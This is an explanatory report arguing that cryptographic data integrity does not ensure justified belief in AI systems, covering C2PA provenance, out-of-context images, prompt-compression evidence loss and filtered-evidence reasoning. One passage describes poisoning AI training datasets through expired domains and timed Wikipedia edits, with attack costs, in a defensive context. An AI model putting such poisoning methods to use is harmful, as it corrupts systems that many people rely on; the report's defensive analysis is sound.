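# Why data integrity does not guarantee justified belief in AI systems

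## What data integrity certifies and what justified belief requires

In computer security, data has integrity when nobody has altered it without authorisation since it was created, sent or stored. This is the core sense in *data integrity*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Engineers check for integrity with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. Security agencies now urge builders of artificial intelligence systems to run the same checks on the data those systems learn from and read.

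In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, a belief is justified when its holder has good enough grounds for it, whether or not it is true. An AI system can receive only intact, accurate data and still reach unjustified conclusions when a person or process has selected the data, removed the context that gave it meaning, or left out opposing evidence. Data integrity and justified belief are easy to confuse because tampering with evidence is an obvious way to produce unfounded beliefs.

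### Rival definitions of integrity

NIST collects differing definitions from many security publications. One variant widens the narrow sense to cover accidental change and loss. NIST's separate entry for *integrity* lists about two dozen wordings, among them "Quality of being complete and unaltered" and one that includes preserving the accuracy of the data. The US intelligence community's definition is broader still. It appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with US and foreign partner agencies, and it defines integrity as how far one can trust data given its provenance (the recorded history of who made it, when, how, and what they did to it) and its fit with other data.

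Other definitions explicitly exclude these extra properties. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* reprints the definition from ANSI/ISA-99, a 2007 American standard for industrial control systems. A note to that definition specifies that the term covers the constancy of data values, but not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) makes the same distinction and names the excluded properties. "Correctness integrity" means that the information is accurate and consistent, and "source integrity" means that the data is trustworthy because its sources and handling are. If a faulty sensor in a cold store logs 4 degrees when the room is at 9, and nobody changes the log afterwards, the log has data integrity but lacks correctness integrity.

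From here on, data integrity means only that data has not been altered without authorisation, which is the property the standard tools test. Including trustworthiness in the definition would close part of the gap between integrity and justified belief, but only by definition, since hashes would be no better at detecting untrustworthy sources. Completeness is also treated as a separate property. An answer is complete, relative to a stated collection, when it includes everything in that collection that matches the request.

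### How a hash and a signature detect alteration

A hash function takes a string of bits, such as the contents of a file, and returns a fixed-length string called the message digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies that, for an approved function, it should be computationally infeasible to find an input that yields a digest specified in advance, or to find two different inputs that yield the same digest.

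A publisher runs a file through a hash function and publishes the resulting digest. A recipient runs the received copy through the same function and compares the two digests. If they differ, the file has changed. If they match, the recipient can treat the copy as identical to the original, because a forger would have needed a second file with the same digest. Weaker checks miss some changes. Shirey gives the example of a single parity bit, which catches a change to an odd number of bits but misses a change to an even number.

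A bare hash has an obvious weakness, which is that an attacker who can replace both the file and the published digest will go unnoticed. A digital signature deals with this by tying the digest to a secret. Shirey explains it with the customary Alice and Bob. Alice holds a private key, which she keeps to herself, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. She hashes her message, encrypts the digest with her private key, and sends Bob the message along with the result, which is the signature. Bob decrypts the signature with Alice's public key, hashes the message himself and compares the two digests. If they are equal, he accepts the message as hers and unchanged; if not, somebody altered the message or the signature on the way. (In some schemes Bob cannot recover the digest from the signature, but he can still test whether the two fit.)

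The mathematics shows only that someone with the private key signed. To connect the key with Alice, Bob needs more evidence, typically a certificate in which a trusted third party vouches that the key is hers. He then has the two assurances named in NIST's *Digital Signatures*, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

According to NIST's *Integrity authentication*, the assurance that data has not changed starts when someone creates the signature or code for it. Any mistake or lie already in the data is protected from change just as a truth would be. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes a specification for digitally signed credentials. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." NSA passes on a similar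 caution about Content Credentials, a scheme for attaching signed provenance to media files. The metadata alone cannot establish whether the content is "true".

Checking one item also reveals nothing about items that never arrived. In network security, Shirey distinguishes a service that protects each packet of data individually from one that protects a whole stream, and only the stream service can detect a missing packet. Even then, a packet counts as deleted only if the source sent it and the destination never received it, so the service cannot detect a fact that the source chose not to send. Cryptographers can prove that a search result is complete, but only relative to a collection that somebody assembled.

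Shirey defines "deception" as a circumstance in which an authorised party may receive false data and believe it to be true. This leaves a gap in the security vocabulary, because the definition does not cover deceiving someone with true data.

### Belief, grounds and defeat

To determine what would entitle the recipient to a conclusion, we first need to settle what counts as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes outright belief, which is close to being sure, from merely thinking something probable. It also gives an example of how actions can reveal belief. Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it". He then phones his insurance company, which would be hard to explain if he meant what he said.

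For this report, an AI system's belief consists of what it asserts, how confidently it asserts it, and what it acts on. If a travel assistant says a train is running, expresses no doubt and buys a ticket, it believes in this sense that the train will run. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles human conviction. The assistant's statements and actions can also conflict, as Walter's did, if it expresses doubt about the train but buys the ticket anyway.

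A belief can be true without being justified. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, William flips a coin and feels certain, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It lands tails, so his belief was true but unjustified. If he had looked at the coin on the floor, the same belief would have been justified. Plato gives an example closer to the present subject, in which a lawyer uses sophistry to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true, and the jurors believe it without knowing it.

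A justified belief can also be false. Gettier (1963) starts from this premise in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, and one of his cases illustrates it. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job, and the company's president assures Smith that Jones will get it. Smith reasonably believes this, but he will get the job himself.

A justified belief must also be based on good grounds, and merely having them available is not enough. In another example from the Stanford entry, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous when a black cat crosses her path. She has good evidence for her conclusion but does not base it on that evidence. An AI system that retrieved a sound document but answered from a guess would be in a similar position.

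Smith relied on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for any case of one person telling another something, so a neighbour who mentions that the bakery closes at noon is giving testimony. In this report, the word also covers documents, posts, records and anything else that a recipient accepts because a source says it. People depend on testimony for most of what they believe about history, science and politics, and a language model depends on it even more because it is trained on text that others wrote. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to accept testimony, and their theories lead to different conclusions about AI systems.

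Justification can also be lost. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) describes someone who takes a bowl marked "sugar", stirs some of its contents into a coffee and tastes salt. The label justified the belief that the bowl held sugar until the person tasted the coffee. A consideration that removes or weakens justification is called a defeater. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater, such as the salty taste, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. In his example from *Justification and Defeat*, an object looks red, and then one learns that red lights are shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red no longer shows that it is.

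### Three ways intact inputs mislead

Selection is the most familiar way that authentic data can mislead. According to a US Federal Trade Commission complaint, the online retailer Fashion Nova automatically posted four- and five-star reviews of its products from late 2015 until November 2019 and withheld hundreds of thousands of lower ones. A shopper, or an AI shopping assistant, could have read only genuine reviews and still overestimated the quality of the clothes.

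Suppose 100 customers review a coat, 60 giving it five stars and 40 giving it one. The average is 3.4. If the site withholds the 40 one-star reviews, it shows an average of 5, and a signature on every posted review would still verify. The 60 posted reviews would be excellent evidence if they were the only reviews. The problem is the reporting rule, by which a source decides which of its facts to pass on. The FTC accordingly alleged that Fashion Nova had misrepresented the posted reviews as reflecting the views of everyone who submitted one. The company settled, and the final order that the FTC (2022) announced required it to pay $4.2 million. For the shopper, learning the reporting rule is an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the stars as little reason to think the coat is good without showing that the coat is bad.

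Data can lose its context without anyone choosing to remove it. For example, a data feed that has always given distances in miles may switch to kilometres, and the numbers may arrive without the note announcing the switch. An AI system that uses the feed then reads 100 as 100 miles when the true distance is about 62. NSA mentions this kind of unit change as a cause of "data drift", its term for input data that comes to differ from what a model learned on, and separately warns that missing metadata makes data hard to interpret. A hash computed over the numbers will still match, because no one has altered them since they were produced.

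Counterevidence is missing when a specific piece of evidence that would lower confidence in a conclusion exists but does not reach the system. For example, a travel assistant reads the railway's genuine timetable and reports that the 8:15 will run, but it never fetched the railway's equally genuine notice cancelling the train.

The signature on a certificate still verifies after the issuing authority withdraws the certificate, so the authority puts withdrawn certificates on a revocation list. If a program cannot interpret a feature of the list that is marked critical, Shirey says, it must not assume that certificates absent from the list are valid, because the list may be incomplete. A certificate's absence is evidence of its validity only if the program would have found a revocation had there been one.

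Selection and missing counterevidence overlap, and the withheld reviews were an example of both, but the two problems call for different remedies. A recipient of selected evidence needs to know the rule that produced the whole body of evidence, while the traveller, who is missing counterevidence, needs only one notice. It is also unclear whether the assistant's belief was unjustified before anyone saw the notice or only unlucky. The answer probably depends on whether the assistant should have looked for it.

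### What integrity does achieve

Integrity checks rule out forgery and undetected alteration, as long as the cryptography is sound and the keys are not compromised. This protection is valuable for AI data because altering it can be very cheap. NSA describes split-view poisoning, an attack on training datasets that link to material hosted elsewhere on the web. When some of the linked domains expire, an attacker buys them and puts up different content, which is then included when someone next downloads the dataset. Gaining control of enough of a dataset to do damage often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one large collection, COYO-700M. The procedure described above defends against this attack. The curator stores a hash of each item when listing it, and the downloader discards anything that no longer matches.

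Signatures also attribute data to a signer, which makes it hard for the signer to disown it. Recipients need this attribution because they must know who a source is before they can weigh its record. Integrity is therefore useful, even though it is not sufficient for justified belief.

The same guidance describes a second attack, frontrunning, that hashes cannot detect. Someone edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, too late for other editors to correct the page. NSA cites an estimate that as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way. The snapshot would still match its hash, because the bad edits were made before it was taken. NSA therefore recommends taking snapshots of the pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to check them. For sampling bias, the guidance recommends audits and training data that represents all the relevant information on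 a topic, and does not list hashes or signatures.

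## A genuine photograph with the wrong caption

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street in Gdańsk in March 2025, using a camera that signs its pictures. In October 2026, somebody reposts the unaltered file with the caption "Lyon this morning". The photograph still has full data integrity, but the caption misleads an AI system, which reads the post and tells a user that Lyon is flooded.

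Researchers call a genuine photograph with the wrong caption an out-of-context image. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark, separates such images from forgeries and deepfakes because the image is authentic and only the caption puts it in the wrong context.

### What the camera signs

The camera follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with over 300 members, and attaches a record called a Content Credential, or manifest, to each picture. According to a C2PA explainer (2025), a manifest has three components. Assertions are statements about the picture, the claim connects those statements to the signer, and a digital signature makes changes to the whole detectable.

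Every manifest must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to this particular image. C2PA's technical standard, *Content Credentials*, includes an example of a camera photograph whose manifest also holds a thumbnail and details of the camera. The camera embeds the manifest in the JPEG file. Assertions can include the date, time, GPS location and whether a camera or an AI model made the picture, according to Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025) in *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report.

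A program called a validator checks the reposted file. It verifies the signature and the signer's certificate, then hashes the assertions and compares the results with the signed claim. It also hashes the file's bytes, skipping any ranges that the manifest excludes. The excluded ranges must cover the manifest itself, since a manifest cannot contain its own hash. If this hash equals the one in the hard binding, the validator records a match. If the manifest also excludes other bytes, such as some of the metadata, the validator must note this.

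C2PA's software library then reports one of three results, which docs.rs' *ValidationState* defines. "Invalid" means the manifest is malformed, "Valid" means its structure and cryptography pass the checks, and "Trusted" means the signer's certificate also leads back to a trusted authority. The library reports the Gdańsk photograph as "Trusted". The caption doesn't affect the result because the reposter typed it into the post, outside the file that the camera hashed.

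C2PA acknowledges this limit in its explainer, which states that Content Credentials offer no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". They establish only that the data is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list. C2PA also acknowledges that "provenance is not always complete", since somebody may edit a file without updating its record. A later signer can add a new credential, and C2PA holds that people can then trust the file if they trust that signer. But the new credential doesn't fill in the missing history, so the reader is trusting the signer to have looked into it.

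### When a date and place expose the caption

Provenance can still help a lot in exposing false captions. If the manifest records when and where the photograph was taken, anyone who opens it will see March 2025 and Gdańsk. This is a rebutting defeater for the belief that the picture shows Lyon, but only an undercutting defeater for the belief that Lyon is flooded, since Lyon may be flooded anyway.

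A manifest with no capture date may still expose an old picture that someone passes off as new. An independent authority can add a trusted time-stamp, which establishes that the picture and its manifest existed at a given moment. A picture time-stamped in March 2025 cannot show an event from October 2026. A recent time-stamp does not establish that a picture is new, however, because someone can sign an old photograph today.

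Audiences seem to welcome provenance information. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a BBC trial in which 83% of about 1,200 self-selecting users reported trusting content more after seeing its provenance. This is encouraging for honest publishers, but it doesn't show whether those users would have caught a false caption. With the Gdańsk photograph, extra trust would help the reposter unless users also compared the date with the caption.

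The defence fails if the manifest has no date or place to compare with the caption. Neither is compulsory, and C2PA strongly encourages camera and software makers to let creators choose whether to include certain provenance data. A photographer working under a hostile government has good reason to leave the location out.

Perhaps more often, the manifest will be missing. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so its absence is not a sign of deceit. A watermark in the image, or a fingerprint computed from it, can help locate a copy of the manifest if someone kept one. Fingerprint searches usually return near matches rather than exact ones, and C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

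*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, found that validators can also display dates and locations other than the originals. Two validators can give different results for the same picture, and some signed files become unverifiable within months. The researchers advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

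A correct date doesn't help readers who never see it. C2PA's design guidance describes four levels of display, and the first shows only that credentials exist and whether they pass validation. A reader who stops there sees a mark of approval beside a false caption. The mark may also be fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that anyone can paste the logo onto a picture. An AI model that receives only the pixels has no manifest to check.

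Finally, a caption can match the manifest and still be false. Suppose the reposter gives the right city and day but says saboteurs opened a dam, when the cause was heavy rain. No field in the manifest contradicts that claim. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), credentials are evidence about how a file was produced, and the event and the caption still need independent corroboration.

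### How well models detect out-of-context images

Without credentials, a detector has to work from the picture, the caption and any other evidence it can find. Researchers built the first large test collections automatically. NewsCLIPpings, from 2021, pairs news photographs with captions that do not belong to them. A later benchmark, VERITE, added controls to make models compare the image with the text, because the text alone can reveal the answer. *NepOOC-M* reports this problem in its own data and attributes it largely to how the benchmark was built. A high score on such a test may show only that a model has learned what mismatched captions look like.

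*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026) uses real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. It scores the authenticity of each image or video separately from whether the claim put it in the right context. The overall verdict depends on context, truth and omissions, but not on authenticity, so an honestly labelled AI-generated picture can pass, while the Gdańsk photograph fails. Of roughly 12,000 images and videos, the automated process judged 5,726 to be in the wrong context and 3,659 to be inauthentic; some may be both. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the context judgements but only 73% of the authenticity judgements.

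They then tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, with and without web search. Models rated each claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact). The table shows the mean squared error on claims with images, where lower is better. A completely reversed verdict has a squared error of 4, and always answering "not enough information" gives a mean of about 1. The researchers regard 0.1 as acceptable.

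| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.451 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.553 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.644 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.508 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4o (an earlier generation) | 1.050 | 1.141 |

Search cut the best model's error by 70%, as we would expect if the deciding facts lie outside the picture. The remaining error is equivalent to reversing about one verdict in 30 and getting the rest exactly right. GPT-4o did not improve with search, so access to the facts is not enough by itself. These figures cover every kind of claim with an image, so the models could be better or worse at detecting out-of-context photographs alone.

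Many of the models also leaned strongly towards rating claims as compromised. Across all claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro without search had an error of 0.049 on compromised claims and 1.210 on intact ones, which is worse than never committing to an answer. A detector with that bias is more likely to reject a true caption than to accept a false one.

A more direct approach is to recover the missing context. *NewsRECON* (2026) presents a method that retrieves news articles to identify when and where a news image was taken. If the method works on a given picture, it supplies the date and location that a stripped manifest would have held.

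### Recognising the impression but not the mechanism

Newer models are good at working out what a misleading message will lead people to believe, but much worse at explaining how it misleads them. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five models on 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. The models received the text of each claim and some context, such as the speaker, place and date, but no images or evidence from the fact-checkers.

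In one task, the models stated what a reader would probably conclude, and between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference answer in meaning. In another, they chose the misleading mechanism from a list that included fabrication, omission, miscontextualisation and "not misleading". Yi scored this task with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Fable 5 had the best average across the labels, 0.520, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.383. On miscontextualisation, the label that fits the Gdańsk photograph, scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.523.

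This is probably because the two tasks need different information. A model can infer what readers will believe from "Lyon this morning" alone. Identifying the trick as an old photograph rather than, say, a fabricated one requires information about where the picture came from, which the message omits. Yi likewise finds that mechanisms are hardest to identify when they depend on omitted or displaced information.

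The evidence does not show that models reliably recognise misleading messages. Stating the impression a message gives is different from judging that impression to be false. Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, and the best F1 on that label was 0.393.

### When the context disappears inside the system

An AI system can also remove context from its own inputs. Long documents are expensive to process, so developers often have a program shorten them before a model reads them. The program may delete whole sentences and leave the rest unchanged. Since the operator authorised the shortening, it does not breach data integrity. A hash would show that the text had changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

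Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, give the example of a compressor that deletes the sentence "Drive on the right" from an American travel guide. When asked which side cars drive on, one model still answers "the right", because that is its default. A developer who compares the answers before and after compression sees no problem. The system then passes the shortened guide to a second model, which answers "the left" because its default is different. Lei and Liu call this silent evidence loss.

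The first model's answer is true, but the guide no longer supports it. In the data, it seems uncommon for the model to have known such an answer from training. In 751 cases, the model kept its answer after the only mention of a key fact was deleted, but it could answer correctly with no context at all in just 87 of them.

Losing a qualification can do similar damage. If the guide adds that drivers keep left in the US Virgin Islands and the compressor drops that clause, the answer is still "the right", which is wrong for a traveller going there. Lei and Liu measured the loss of supporting sentences, not of exceptions like this one.

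For each question, they deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, another sentence of equal length from the same paragraph. Matching the lengths matters because removing any text can change a model's output. In their development data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63–78% of pairs, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the supporting sentence is still there.

Their detector, SELD, looks at the answers that the model did not give. Just before answering, a model assigns a log-probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. SELD takes these values for the original and the shortened text, subtracts the average from each set to get two vectors, *o* and *x*, and computes

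SELD = 1 − (*o* · *x*) / (‖*o*‖ ‖*x*‖).

In a vocabulary of three answers, "right", "left" and "middle", the centred values might be 4, −3 and −1 before compression and 4, −1 and −3 after it. "Right" has the highest value both times, but the other two have swapped values, so SELD is 1 − 22/26, or about 0.15. If all three values had doubled instead, SELD would be 0, because the model would have become more confident without changing the values' relative sizes.

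The main test used 2,414 new questions and four models. Among pairs with unchanged answers, SELD gave the higher score to the deletion of evidence in 82.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, did so in 70.3% of cases, because the few most likely tokens dominate it. Checking whether the original answer had become less likely worked in 53.9%. Lei and Liu also swapped words inside text that a real compressor, LLMLingua-2, had cut by half. Where the answers stayed the same, SELD was right in 77.6% of cases and Jensen–Shannon divergence in 63.9%.

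Ranking two edits of the same text is easier than deciding whether a single compressed text is safe to use. Lei and Liu say that comparing scores across different questions would need further calibration. They tested only English question answering, on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. SELD needs the original text for comparison, so the check has to happen before the system discards the original.

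## An advocate who says only true things

An advocate can mislead by choosing which true statements to make, even if each one is presented in its proper context. The receiver then gets filtered evidence, which is true evidence selected because it favours a conclusion.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is trying to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond, and you cannot look inside. The law forbids him to lie, but he need not tell you everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is evidence of a diamond because boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones. But if boxes have enough features, he can always find some that suggest a diamond, and a buyer who takes each one at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

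Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer has learned more than the fact about the stamp. The buyer has also learned that this arguer, with his particular habits, chose to mention it. If H is the hypothesis and E the fact reported, Bayes' theorem should therefore take the report as its input:

P(H | source reported E) = P(source reported E | H) × P(H) / P(source reported E).

To evaluate the hypothesis, the receiver compares P(source reported E | H), the probability that the source would make this report if the hypothesis were true, with the probability of the same report if the hypothesis were false. Both depend on the reporting rule as well as on the facts. Conditioning on the report loses no information, because a source that cannot lie reports E only when E is true.

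### The host's rule in the Monty Hall problem

The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. In Yudkowsky's version, one of three rooms contains $100,000 and the others are empty. You pick door 1. The host opens door 2 to show you an empty room, then offers to let you switch to door 3.

Many people reason that because room 2 is empty, the money is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 3. Whether they are right depends on how the host decides which door to open. The table gives the probability that he would open door 2 and reveal an empty room, for each room the money could be in.

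| Host's rule | If the money is in room 1 | If it is in room 3 | Resulting probability of room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens another door with an empty room, choosing at random if he can | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty room only if you picked the money, choosing at random | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Although you see the same empty room in each case, switching is better under the usual rule, makes no difference if the host always opens door 2, and loses if he offers the switch only to players who picked correctly.

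Even the familiar answer of 1/3 assumes that the host chooses at random when both of the other rooms are empty. If he instead opens door 2 with probability *a* in that case, the probability that the money is in room 1 is *a*/(1 + *a*), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Switching never lowers the chance of winning under this rule, but the probability still depends on *a*, which the audience may not know.

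In a related puzzle, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) considers a jailer who never names c if he can avoid it. If this jailer names c, b must be the one who will live, because otherwise the jailer would have named b. Prisoner a has therefore learned that he will die, although the jailer mentioned only c.

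Grünwald and Halpern also explain when a receiver can safely ignore the reporting rule. The report must be equally probable in every possible situation in which it would be true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Unlike the usual host, the host who always opens door 2 meets this condition for the report that room 2 is empty, because he makes that report whether the money is in room 1 or room 3. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

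### Three positive results out of ten

Suppose an advocate wants a receiver to believe that a treatment works. Each trial has a 70% chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 30% chance if it does not. The receiver starts with even odds and knows that the advocate has ten results. The advocate shows three of them, all positive and each validly signed by the laboratory that ran the trial.

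Consider three rules that could have produced this report.

Under the *fixed sample* rule, somebody chose which three trials to show before anyone knew the results. The probability that all three are positive is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the treatment works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it doesn't.

Under the *exactly three* rule, the advocate shows three of his positive results, picked at random, whenever he has at least three. He doesn't make this report if he has zero, one or two positives, so the probability of the report is 1 − (0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸) if the treatment works, and 1 − (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸) if it doesn't.

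Under the *every positive* rule, he shows all his positive results, so if he shows three, the other seven trials were negative. There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten trials are positive, so the probabilities are 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ and 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷.

| Reporting rule | P(report) if the treatment works | P(report) if it does not | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 0.343 | 0.027 | 92.7% |
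| Exactly three | 0.998 | 0.617 | 61.8% |
| Every positive | 0.009 | 0.267 | 3.3% |

With even starting odds, the last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The receiver gets the same three intact documents each time but, depending on the rule, should be nearly convinced that the treatment works, mildly encouraged, or almost certain that it fails.

The report of exactly three positives is weak evidence because an advocate for a useless treatment can usually produce it too. With 100 trials instead of ten, he could almost always find three positives, and the report would leave the probability that the treatment works at 50%. But if he has ten results and shows only two positives, the receiver can infer that he has no other positives, and the probability falls to 0.6%.

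Small details of the rule also matter. Suppose the advocate shows his earliest three positives instead of picking three at random. If they come from trials 1, 2 and 3, the receiver knows nothing about the other seven, and the answer is 92.7%. If they come from trials 8, 9 and 10, the first seven must have been negative, and the answer is 3.3%. A system that removes the trial numbers before passing on the results would lose this information.

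A receiver can also learn from when the advocate stops talking. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky argues that your confidence should rise while the clever arguer adds points, then drop sharply when he finishes, because he has run out of points. In the trial example, if an advocate following the every-positive rule presents his results one at a time, confidence goes from 50% to 50.7%, 54.0% and then 61.8% after the third. It falls to 3.3% if he stops there on his own, but should stay at 61.8% if someone interrupts him. An AI system that reads a truncated document therefore needs to know whether the author stopped or the software cut the text off.

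Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome fact an advocate offers, since a blue stamp is still evidence. People who already know a dispute well have probably heard their own side's best points, so they have no reason to imagine unheard ones that would cancel the other side's. He is more worried about someone hearing one side of an argument for the first time.

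Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two opposed advocates, on the theory that for any piece of evidence, one of them will have a motive to present it. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but he notes that real questions often have more.

Two opposing advocates reveal all the evidence only if each shows everything that helps their side. In the trial example, suppose an opponent has access to the same ten results and shows exactly three negatives. The receiver can then infer that there are between three and seven positives, which is equally likely whether or not the treatment works, so the probability that it works returns to 50%. Yet if there were seven positives, the probability given all ten results would have been 96.7%.

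### When the receiver does not know the rule

A receiver who knows the reporting rule can correct for it. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack Davis uses an example from Yudkowsky to show how far wrong a receiver can go by assuming the wrong rule. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, someone flips it ten times, and the speaker reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the probability is 0.06.

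With enough data, a speaker can easily support even an extreme falsehood using only true reports. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails, and by reporting only those, a speaker can persuade a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

A receiver who is unsure of the rule can assign probabilities to several possible rules. In the treatment example, suppose the three rules seem equally likely beforehand. The receiver averages the probabilities of the report under each rule, which gives 0.450 if the treatment works and 0.304 if it does not, and concludes that there is a 59.7% probability that it works. Averaging the probabilities that the treatment works under each rule would give 52.6%, which is wrong because the report is also evidence about the rule. The report is much more likely under the exactly-three rule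 than under the others, and the receiver should now think that rule 71% likely.

But this requires some idea of which rules are possible and how likely each one is. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) proposes a cautious method for when the receiver has no such idea. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and truthfully tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If you hear {1, 2, 3, 4}, how likely is a 3?

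The probability of a 3 after the report {1, 2, 3, 4} depends on how the speaker chooses between the two reports when the roll is a 3 or a 4, since both are then true. If the speaker tosses a coin, the probability is 1/6. If the speaker always prefers {1, 2, 3, 4}, it is 1/4, the obvious answer, and if the speaker always prefers {3, 4, 5, 6}, it is zero. No rule could make the obvious answer right for both reports. The speaker must announce {1, 2, 3, 4} after rolling a 1, so coarsening at random would require the same announcement after every 3 and 4. But the speaker must also announce {3, 4, 5, 6} after rolling a 5, so it would require that announcement after every 3 and 4 too.

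Van Ommen and colleagues treat the problem as a game against a speaker who tries to make prediction as hard as possible. They look for the prediction that limits the receiver's expected loss whatever rule the speaker uses. With logarithmic loss, the best prediction after hearing {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. In the Monty Hall problem, the method gives the familiar 1/3 and 2/3.

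They don't claim that real speakers usually want to be uninformative. A newspaper may want sales, and a company may want to look successful. The method protects a receiver who knows nothing about the source's motives, but it ignores any clues about them.

It also requires a list of the messages the speaker could have sent, which is often unavailable. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin. Her headquarters radios that it doesn't know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular part of it. To handle this properly, she would need to consider everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said each thing. But she is unlikely to have anticipated such an odd message.

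Another possible defence is to compare many sources. Davis points out that if only a few speakers filter their reports, those reports will differ from everyone else's. The defence fails when a whole community filters in the same direction, perhaps because its members fear punishment for mentioning awkward facts. Their reports will then agree with one another and give a distorted picture, even if every statement is honest.

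Davis recommends that people who must filter disclose how they do it. This would also help with the treatment. An advocate who says "these are all the positives I have" lets the receiver calculate 3.3% immediately, but he has every reason not to say it.

### How scepticism can force full disclosure

Economists reply, more optimistically, that the receiver may not need the advocate's cooperation. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether the law needs to make sellers disclose what they know, or whether a ban on lying is enough. Its main example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller cannot lie, but he can print the exact number on the box, a vaguer statement such as "at least three apples", or nothing.

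If the seller prints nothing on the box, a rational buyer should conclude that it is empty. A seller with three apples could have printed "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with the label, so the seller does best by disclosing the exact number. The argument works even for a monopolist whom the buyers have never dealt with before and will never meet again.

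Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Economists call the process unravelling, because in any group of sellers who hide their quality, the sellers will reveal it one after another, starting with the best.

The treatment example shows how this happens. Suppose that every advocate with at least three positive results shows exactly three, so receivers are 61.8% confident in each treatment. An advocate whose ten results are all positive can make receivers much more confident by showing all ten. Once such advocates do this, receivers know that anyone still showing three has at most nine positives, and their confidence in those treatments falls to 61.1%. Advocates with nine positives then have a reason to show more than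 three too.

| Most positives held by anyone still showing three | Receiver's confidence on seeing three | Confidence if that advocate shows all ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.8% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 61.1% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 57.9% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 36.5% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 20.7% | 50.0% |
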